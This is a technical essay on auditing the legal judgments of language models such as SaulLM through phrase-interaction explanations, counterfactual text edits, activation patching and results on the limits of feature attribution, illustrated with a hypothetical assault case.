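A human comparison would make the ratios much easier to interpret. Lawyers who saw only "with a shovel" might also think assault more likely, which would count as an unreliable effect in their answers too. Measuring the ten single-phrase AND effects takes eleven versions of a case, one with all the phrases hidden and ten with one phrase visible. Researchers could give each version to a different group of lawyers, so that nobody remembers phrases hidden in their version, and ask how likely each charge is. If the lawyers' ratio were also near 40% in Andy's case, SaulLM's 41.5% would be weak evidence of a fault specific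 to the model.

*Not ready for the bench*, by Purushothama, Min and colleagues, compared how models and people interpret legal texts. The models' judgments were unstable under small changes to the prompt and matched human judgments poorly. These findings are a reason to distrust legal answers from such models, but they can't show whether the audit's interactions are faithful, because they concern the answers.

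An independent replication would also need the ten phrases and the experts' votes for every case, because both affect the ratio. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), an earlier version of the audit, gives the same main findings for the same four models, so it adds no independent support.

Newer models call for partly different methods, because the audit hides phrases by replacing their embeddings, and outsiders cannot do that with a model they can only reach through a company's service. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using prompts with more or less detail about what counts as legally meaningful reasoning. It includes the written reasoning that the audit left out, though a model's written reasons are not necessarily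 faithful either.

### Later uses of the same interactions

Several 2026 papers use phrase or word interactions to study how models change. Their results are relevant to the audit but don't fill its main gaps.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* covers 50 open models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. In these main tests, the researchers changed only the prompt's formatting, such as capital letters and separators. In example cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled, or shrank by more than half. Interactions among only a few words were the most stable. Further tests on open-ended tasks, with paraphrased or reordered instructions, supported the paper's general conclusions.

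This matters for the audit because rewording its question might change the effects, and therefore the ratio. But some of the instability may come from the extraction itself, as suggested by the 21% overlap between two runs on the same BERT model and input. Repeating the extraction on an unchanged prompt would show how much instability comes from the method alone.

Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions in models during fine-tuning on emotion labels, legal reasoning or general instructions. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, training mostly removed complex interactions that cancelled each other out. Later it added new ones of the same kind, as the gap between the models' errors on training and test data grew.

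The study checked which interactions also appeared in a second model with the same sign. Almost none of the removed interactions did, while in most settings more than half of the surviving ones did, measured by strength. However, a strong interaction is more likely both to survive training and to exceed the threshold in another model. To show that survival itself matters, the researchers would have to compare surviving and removed interactions of equal initial strength.

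In distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* compares the strongest 10% of interactions in teacher and student. In three student models, the overlap was 19.8% to 22.0% before distillation and 21.5% to 31.6% afterwards, depending on the method. Two random selections would overlap by 10%, so the agreement is above chance but modest.

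These comparisons are between prompts, training stages or models. The audit still needs comparisons with lawyers who see the same masked cases, and with models trained to follow a known rule about who did what.

### Training a model to improve its ratio

Chen and colleagues suggest using the reliability ratio to weight training cases or as part of a reward. They also suggest a penalty whenever the choice of the next token strengthens unreliable interactions. Another proposal is to train two models together and penalise differences between their interactions, on the grounds that reliable patterns tend to be shared. But if both models associate any weapon with assault, this penalty would not discourage that association.

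The distillation study shows what can go wrong when training targets a measure of this kind. The researchers added a penalty on complex interactions because students with fewer strong complex interactions had performed better. A small penalty improved most of the students. The researchers then increased the penalty step by step in a GPT-2 model with 0.3 billion parameters. Complex interactions kept getting sparser, as intended, but the quality of the answers and the overlap with the teacher first rose and then fell, so the sparsity figure alone would not have revealed that the model was getting worse.

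Training on the reliability ratio could cause the same problem, since a model can raise the ratio without reasoning any better. It would also require expert labels for each new case and 1,024 model runs for each exact calculation with ten phrases, repeated as the model changes. Developers who try it should judge success by something the training does not reward, such as whether the model still names the right charge when the second attacker's weapon or the outcome of the attack changes.

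## Confirming the result by editing the text and looking inside the model

The interactions and the reliability ratio come from the same table of masked scores, so recalculating either one cannot confirm a suspected spurious pattern. The auditor needs evidence that does not depend on how the method splits the score. The easiest to get is the deletion effect, which is the change in the score after deleting one phrase from the full text.

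### The deletion effect

When the complete text is visible, every AND and OR effect counts towards the score. Hiding phrase i switches off the AND effects of all sets that contain i. An OR effect still counts as long as another phrase in its set is visible, so the only OR effect to disappear is that of i alone. The formula with which Chen and colleagues prove exact match therefore gives

deletion effect of i = −(sum of the AND effects of all sets that contain i + OR effect of i alone)

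The minus sign is there because removing a phrase that supports the answer lowers the score. For the review "not bad", the AND effects were −0.2 for "not", −2.0 for "bad" and +3.2 for the pair, so the deletion effect of "not" is −(−0.2 + 3.2) = −3.0. Subtracting the full review's score from the score of "bad" alone gives the same result, −2.0 − 1.0 = −3.0, without using the interaction effects.

Large effects can cancel in this sum. In Andy's case, "with a shovel" had an effect of +0.93 by itself. Suppose it also had joint effects of −0.40 with "chased", −0.33 with "bit" and −0.20 with "with an axe" (these three numbers are invented). Under the scoring rules, all four effects are unreliable, and their sizes total 1.86. But the effects add up to zero, so removing "with a shovel" from the complete case would not change the score.

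The deletion effect also avoids the problem of tied explanations. The two explanations of "not bad" differed on which word had an effect of its own, but both give −3.0 for deleting "not" and −1.2 for deleting "bad". Every exact explanation must give these numbers, because each is the difference between two scores in the table.

A phrase with a deletion effect of zero may still affect the score, though. If "hit" and "with a shovel" share an OR effect of +0.8, removing either one alone changes nothing, while removing both lowers the score by 0.8. In general, hiding a group of phrases removes the AND effect of every set that includes any of them and the OR effect of every set that lies entirely within the group. The four forbidden phrases in Andy's case form 15 groups of one to four phrases, and the auditor should check all 15. This requires no new model runs because Chen and colleagues computed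 the necessary scores for every case, although they do not report the deletion effects.

The auditor should also record the leading answers with each deletion effect, because another charge can overtake "Assault" even if the score for "Assault" stays the same.

### Editing the case

The deletion effects in the table still depend on the vector that replaces the hidden phrase. The auditor can avoid this by rewriting the case as ordinary, grammatical text and running the model again. The following four edits, made in order, narrow down the cause.

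1. **Delete the forbidden phrase.** Without "with a shovel", the last sentence still reads naturally: "Bob hit Charlie, injuring Charlie and causing Charlie's death." Then delete Bob's whole sentence. Do not remove the blow and keep the death, because a careful reader might then suspect Andy of killing Charlie.
2. **Replace it with a neutral phrase.** "By the gate" keeps the sentence about as long but removes the weapon. Also try another weapon, such as "with a hammer", to see whether the model reacts to weapons in general or to this one.
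3. **Exchange the two people's acts.** Let Bob chase and bite Charlie, and let Andy strike the fatal blow. The text contains exactly the same words as before, but the right charge for Andy is now probably a graver one.
4. **Paraphrase.** Write "struck" for "hit" and "using a spade" for "with a shovel". The facts stay the same, so the judgment should too.

The third edit is the most informative for Andy's case. Chen and colleagues compare the audited models to a bag-of-words model, which would have to give the edited text the same score as the original. A simpler version leaves the description alone and asks about Bob instead of Andy, which changes only one word of the prompt.

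The table shows what each explanation of the shovel's effect predicts for the "Assault" score for Andy.

| Possible cause | Delete "with a shovel" | Replace it | Exchange the acts | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of nearly empty texts | Little change | Little change | "Assault" falls and a graver charge rises | Little change |
| Reaction to any weapon | Score falls | Falls with "by the gate" but not with "with a hammer" | Little change | Little change |
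| Reaction to the word "shovel" | Score falls | Falls with both | Little change | Falls with "spade" |
| Use of Bob's blow to explain the death | Little change while "hit" remains | Little change | "Assault" falls and a graver charge rises | Little change |

The first and last rows look the same, but the auditor can tell them apart by deleting Bob's blow and keeping the death. The score should fall if the model was using the blow to explain the death. For most purposes the auditor can skip this test, because in both situations the shovel does not count against Andy in the complete case. A real model may also combine several of these causes. For example, it might keep track of who did what and still add a little for every weapon. The score for "Assault" would then fall after both the exchange and the deletion.

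To decide what counts as "little change," the auditor can reword parts of the case that no charge depends on, such as the date, and measure how much the score varies. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.42, so a fall of 0.2 in one case could easily be chance. Over 50 similar cases, the standard error of the average difference is 0.42 / √50 ≈ 0.06, so an average fall of 0.2 would be clear evidence of a real change.

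Comparing scores before and after an edit is better than extracting new interactions and comparing those. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that when a trivial change to the prompt's format altered the answer, only 2.7% to 6.8% of the salient interactions kept both their sign and roughly their size. An auditor who saw an interaction change after an edit would therefore not know whether the change in meaning caused it.

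Editing also works for models that the audit's method can't be used on, such as those that reason in writing or are available only through a company's service. The auditor can run each edited version 20 times and count how often the answer is "Assault". Ten versions of a case take 200 runs, while running all 1,024 masked versions 20 times each would take 20,480.

### The robbery victim's occupation

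The audit contains one such edit. Changing the robbery victim from a judge to a volunteer changed SaulLM's answer from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". The victim's job doesn't affect whether two men with a knife committed robbery, so the changed answer is direct evidence of a fault, and it comes from two complete, natural texts.

The reliability ratio does not reveal the fault. It was higher for the volunteer (84.0%), where the answer was wrong, than for the judge (81.4%). The paper does not explicitly state which ratio belongs to which occupation, but the effects in its diagrams give about 82% for the volunteer and 79% for the judge, which fits this assignment.

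The rule for AND interactions causes part of the problem because it counts the joint effect of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" as reliable. This effect was 0.22 for the judge and 0.06 for the volunteer, so the model's ratio improves when the victim's job influences it. Counting this interaction as unreliable would lower the figures calculated from the diagrams to about 74% for the judge and 80% for the volunteer. The volunteer version would still score higher, because the ratio does not measure whether the answer is right.

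The results for other occupations cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that the interactions containing the occupation are important factors in the change of answer.

| Victim | SaulLM's answer | Effect of the occupation alone | Joint effect with "a day's work" and "belongings" | Reliability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robbery | 0.19 | 0.22 | 81.4% |
| Police officer | Robbery | 0.16 | 0.20 | 84.2% |
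| Lawyer | Robbery | 0.13 | not listed | 82.6% |
| Programmer | Not mentioned | 0.20 | 0.22 | 82.9% |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | not listed | 0.06 | 84.0% |

The programmer's two effects are as large as the judge's, but the answers differ. One reason may be that all the effects explain the score for "Robbery", while the answer also depends on the score for "Not mentioned". To explain the change, the auditor would have to compute interactions on the difference between the two scores, for example the log-probability of the first token of "Robbery" minus that of the first token of "Not mentioned".

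The differences between occupations may also be too small to interpret. The AND effect of "a day's work" alone uses only inputs with the occupation hidden, which are identical across all five versions, so it should not depend on the victim's job. Yet it was 0.62 for the lawyer, 0.55 for the police officer and 0.56 for the programmer. This 0.07 difference must come from the method, for example from how it divides effects between AND and OR or from separately trained masking vectors. The effects of these three occupations themselves also differ by up to 0.07, ranging from 0.13 to 0.20.

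BAI-Law answered "Robbery" for all five occupations, but its ratio ranged from 78.9% to 87.1%. This was a wider range than SaulLM's, even though SaulLM's answer changed.

The edits do not show what kind of bias SaulLM has. Chen and colleagues point out that the answer stayed "Robbery" for the three law-related occupations and changed for the other two. If three "Robbery" answers were assigned at random among the five occupations, this pattern would occur one time in ten. An auditor who suspects that the model favours people in legal jobs should test dozens of occupations of both kinds, using several differently worded descriptions of a robbery.

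The model's answer may also change without its judgment changing. In another of the audit's cases, the defendant stole a package from a postal warehouse. When Chen and colleagues changed the defendant's occupation from lawyer to programmer, SaulLM's answer changed from "Larceny" to "Theft". In many US states, these are two names for much the same offence. Lawyers should decide which answers count as equivalent before the auditor runs the test.

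### Tests of newer models

Studies of newer models have found related faults without computing interactions. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers varied which part came first, and in half of the conditions also asked for a rating after the first part. They ran each combination of case, order and rating procedure 30 times, for a total of 720 trials per model and type of prompt.

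Presenting the same evidence in a different order clearly changed GPT-4o's ratings. A December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 showed a similar but weaker effect. Asking for an early rating also influenced the final one, though in GPT-4o the pattern differed from people's. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or explicit justification did not reliably remove these effects.

The human data came from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training. They also gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, so sensitivity to order does not make a model worse than a lawyer. This sensitivity is still a fault, and the audit's method cannot detect it because every masked version of a case keeps the phrases in the same order.

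Order effects also complicate the exchange test. In Andy's case, the fatal blow comes last. After the exchange, Andy's act is the last thing the model reads, and this alone might change the score. To separate the effect of position from the effect of who did what, the auditor can write four texts, with Andy or Bob striking the fatal blow and either act described first, and then average the scores over the two orders.

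Raina and colleagues tested GPT 5.4's written reasoning on 30 recent human rights cases about freedom of expression. A prompt written with legal experts led to more comprehensive reasoning but not more accurate predictions. The model's reasoning fell far short of the ideal, and human graders were stricter than language models grading the same answers. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor substitute for judging the quality of reasoning. Their study supports the main motive for the legal audit with a different method and a much newer model.

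An auditor can also edit the text to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. If GPT 5.4 writes that the shovel does not matter because it was Bob's, the auditor can remove the shovel from the text and see whether the answer stays the same.

Research on legal answers often concerns either accuracy or stability, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists separate studies of each. An audit of Andy's case needs to test both, because a model that always answers "Assault" is perfectly stable under paraphrase. Only exchanging the acts shows that its answer does not depend on the facts of the case.

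### Looking inside the model

Editing shows how the output depends on the text, but not which internal steps connect them. Activation patching can test those steps by copying part of the model's internal state from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. For Andy's case, it could work as follows.

1. Run the model on the original text and record the score for "Assault", say 3.
2. Run it on the text with the acts exchanged. Record that score, say −1, and save the internal vectors.
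3. Run the original text again, but at one layer and one word, such as "shovel", replace the model's vector with the saved one.
4. If the score is now 1, the replacement has produced half of the total change from 3 to −1.

Repeating this for every layer and word shows where information about the attacker affects the judgment. If the model connects the shovel with its owner, replacing some of the vectors should make it treat Andy as the killer. If no replacement has any effect, and the exchange itself hardly changes the score, the model probably doesn't use information about who held the shovel.

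In their negation study, Zhou and colleagues intervened inside the model and separated mechanisms that a single interaction would have combined. If deleting "with a shovel" has an effect near zero, an auditor could use the same approach to check whether two strong mechanisms are cancelling each other. This would matter for other cases, where only one of them might be active.

Patching has weaknesses similar to those of masking. The patched run mixes internal states from two different texts, a combination that may never occur when the model reads normally. The result also depends on the comparison text. For example, swapping the two men's acts tests for information about who did what, while removing the shovel tests for information about whether a weapon was present.

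Patching can also miss redundant components. If two components both carry the information that Bob held the shovel, patching one may change nothing because the other still carries it. The same thing happens when an auditor deletes only one of two phrases in an OR interaction. Patching components in groups helps, but a large model has far more components than a case has phrases, so nobody can test every combination.

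Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are meant to show a longer chain of steps. The researchers train a substitute for parts of the model whose units are easier to interpret, then trace which units influence each other on a particular prompt. A graph for Andy's case might contain a unit that responds to weapons and a link from it to "Assault".

The substitute only approximates the original model, so a graph can leave out part of the computation or include steps that the model does not use. The first version of the method also took the model's attention as given, without explaining why information moved from one word to another. In Andy's case, the central question is why the model does or does not connect the shovel with Bob. People also have to name the units, and one labeled "weapon held by another person" may respond to something else. An auditor should therefore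 treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the corresponding states in the original model.

All this requires access to the model's internals. Researchers could do it today for the open models in the audit, but outsiders cannot do it for GPT 5.4.

### Models with identical tables

Two models with the same masked scores have the same interactions, even if they work differently inside and behave differently on other texts. Suppose model A adds 1 to the score for "Assault" whenever a shovel appears, while model B adds 1 if Bob holds the shovel and subtracts 1 if Andy does. In all 1,024 masked versions of Andy's case, the names stay visible and Bob holds the shovel whenever it is visible. A and B therefore have identical tables, interactions and reliability ratios. When the auditor swaps the two men's acts, so that Andy holds the shovel, A still adds 1 but B subtracts 1.

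Both models wrongly let Bob's shovel count in the original case. But the audit's conclusion, that the model memorises weapons and does not work out who did what, would be true of A and false of B. A better formula for interactions could not tell the two models apart, because the table lacks the necessary information, which one extra run on the exchanged text provides.

A may be the better guess if, as an advocate of interactions could argue, a trained model is unlikely to follow a rule as odd as B's. But knowledge of how models usually generalise has to come from other experiments, such as tests on models with planted rules.

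### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a related result for methods that give each input feature one number. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function.

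Such methods can fail even on a simple model. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and its score is 0 at an income of 0 and 1 at the applicant's income of 50. Completeness requires an attribution of +1 to income. But the score could rise steadily up to 50 and beyond, or climb to 2 at an income of 40 and then fall, passing through 1 at 50. A small pay rise would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second, although the attribution is the same.

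The theorem generalises this example to any two ways the output might change as one feature varies near its current value. A user who sees only the attribution tries to tell which one the model has. Whatever rule the user follows, the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two possibilities add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin flip also achieves, with 50% for each.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously or takes more than a few distinct values, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with almost any behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

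Because one could object that training does not produce arbitrary functions, Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether a feature mattered locally or in which direction to change it. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

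The theorem does not apply directly to a complete list of interactions. Each phrase in the audit is either shown or hidden, and the proof needs more than two states. The list also contains enough numbers to recover every masked score, so any question about hiding phrases can be answered exactly from it. Shapley values for the same phrases reduce those scores to ten numbers and lose most of the information. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem from single features to groups, but the extension covers questions about several features at once, not lists of interactions.

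The table covers only the presence and absence of "with a shovel", not replacements such as "with a stick", "by the gate" or "with Andy's shovel". If nothing restricts how a model may respond to these other wordings, the interactions don't predict its responses, as models A and B show. To test how well interactions predict the results of natural edits in real models, an auditor can write down the predictions before making the edits.

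Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a feature matters, assuming a limit L on how fast the output can change. If the feature varies over a range δ and the user cares about output changes of at least ε, then n random queries detect such a change with probability at least

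1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

and never report one that is not there. With L = 1, a range of 5% and an output change of 1%, five queries give 1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%. The cost rises steeply with the number of features. For ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

Text has no such limit on the rate of change, since a single "not" can reverse a judgment. The auditor can still test a random sample of paraphrases from a defined collection. If at least 10% of the collection changes the answer, the probability that a sample of 29 includes at least one such paraphrase is at least 1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95%. This requires no assumption about the model, but the result applies only to that collection.

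### Checking someone else's explanation

So far, the auditor has computed the explanation, but a court or a defendant may receive one from a company with an interest in making its model look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines when outsiders can check such explanations. In its setting, the outsiders see a random sample of cases, along with the model's decision and the explanation for each. Each explanation is a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model within that region.

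To check a rule, the outsiders need other cases from the same region. If a region contains one in a million ordinary cases, they need about a million cases to expect one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that smaller regions make the audit harder, and that an audit is possible when the regions are reasonably large. With many input features, the regions are often so small that the outsiders cannot rule out that the company invented the explanations.

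The result applies to auditors who cannot choose their own test cases or look inside the model. It also assumes that each explanation has a definite region and rule, which excludes methods based on Shapley values. An interaction list has something like a region and rule, because it predicts the scores of all masked versions of one case, in which parts of the text are hidden. But masked versions would almost never appear among ordinary cases, so a defendants' group could not check the list by pooling its members' judgments.

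Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving an independent auditor more access, for example to the full model. To verify the arithmetic of an interaction list, the auditor would need only the masking vectors and permission to run the 1,024 masked versions. Even a perfect match would not make the explanation trustworthy, since any table of numbers passes that test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise call agreement within the region necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead.

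If the company offers only ordinary access to the model, the auditor can still do a rough check, provided the service reveals the answer's probability. The auditor uses the deletion formula to add up the published effects that contain "with a shovel", then compares the result with the score change after deleting those words from the text. A large mismatch may come from invented effects, omitted small ones or the difference between deleting words and replacing their vectors, so the company should have to explain it before anyone relies on the list.
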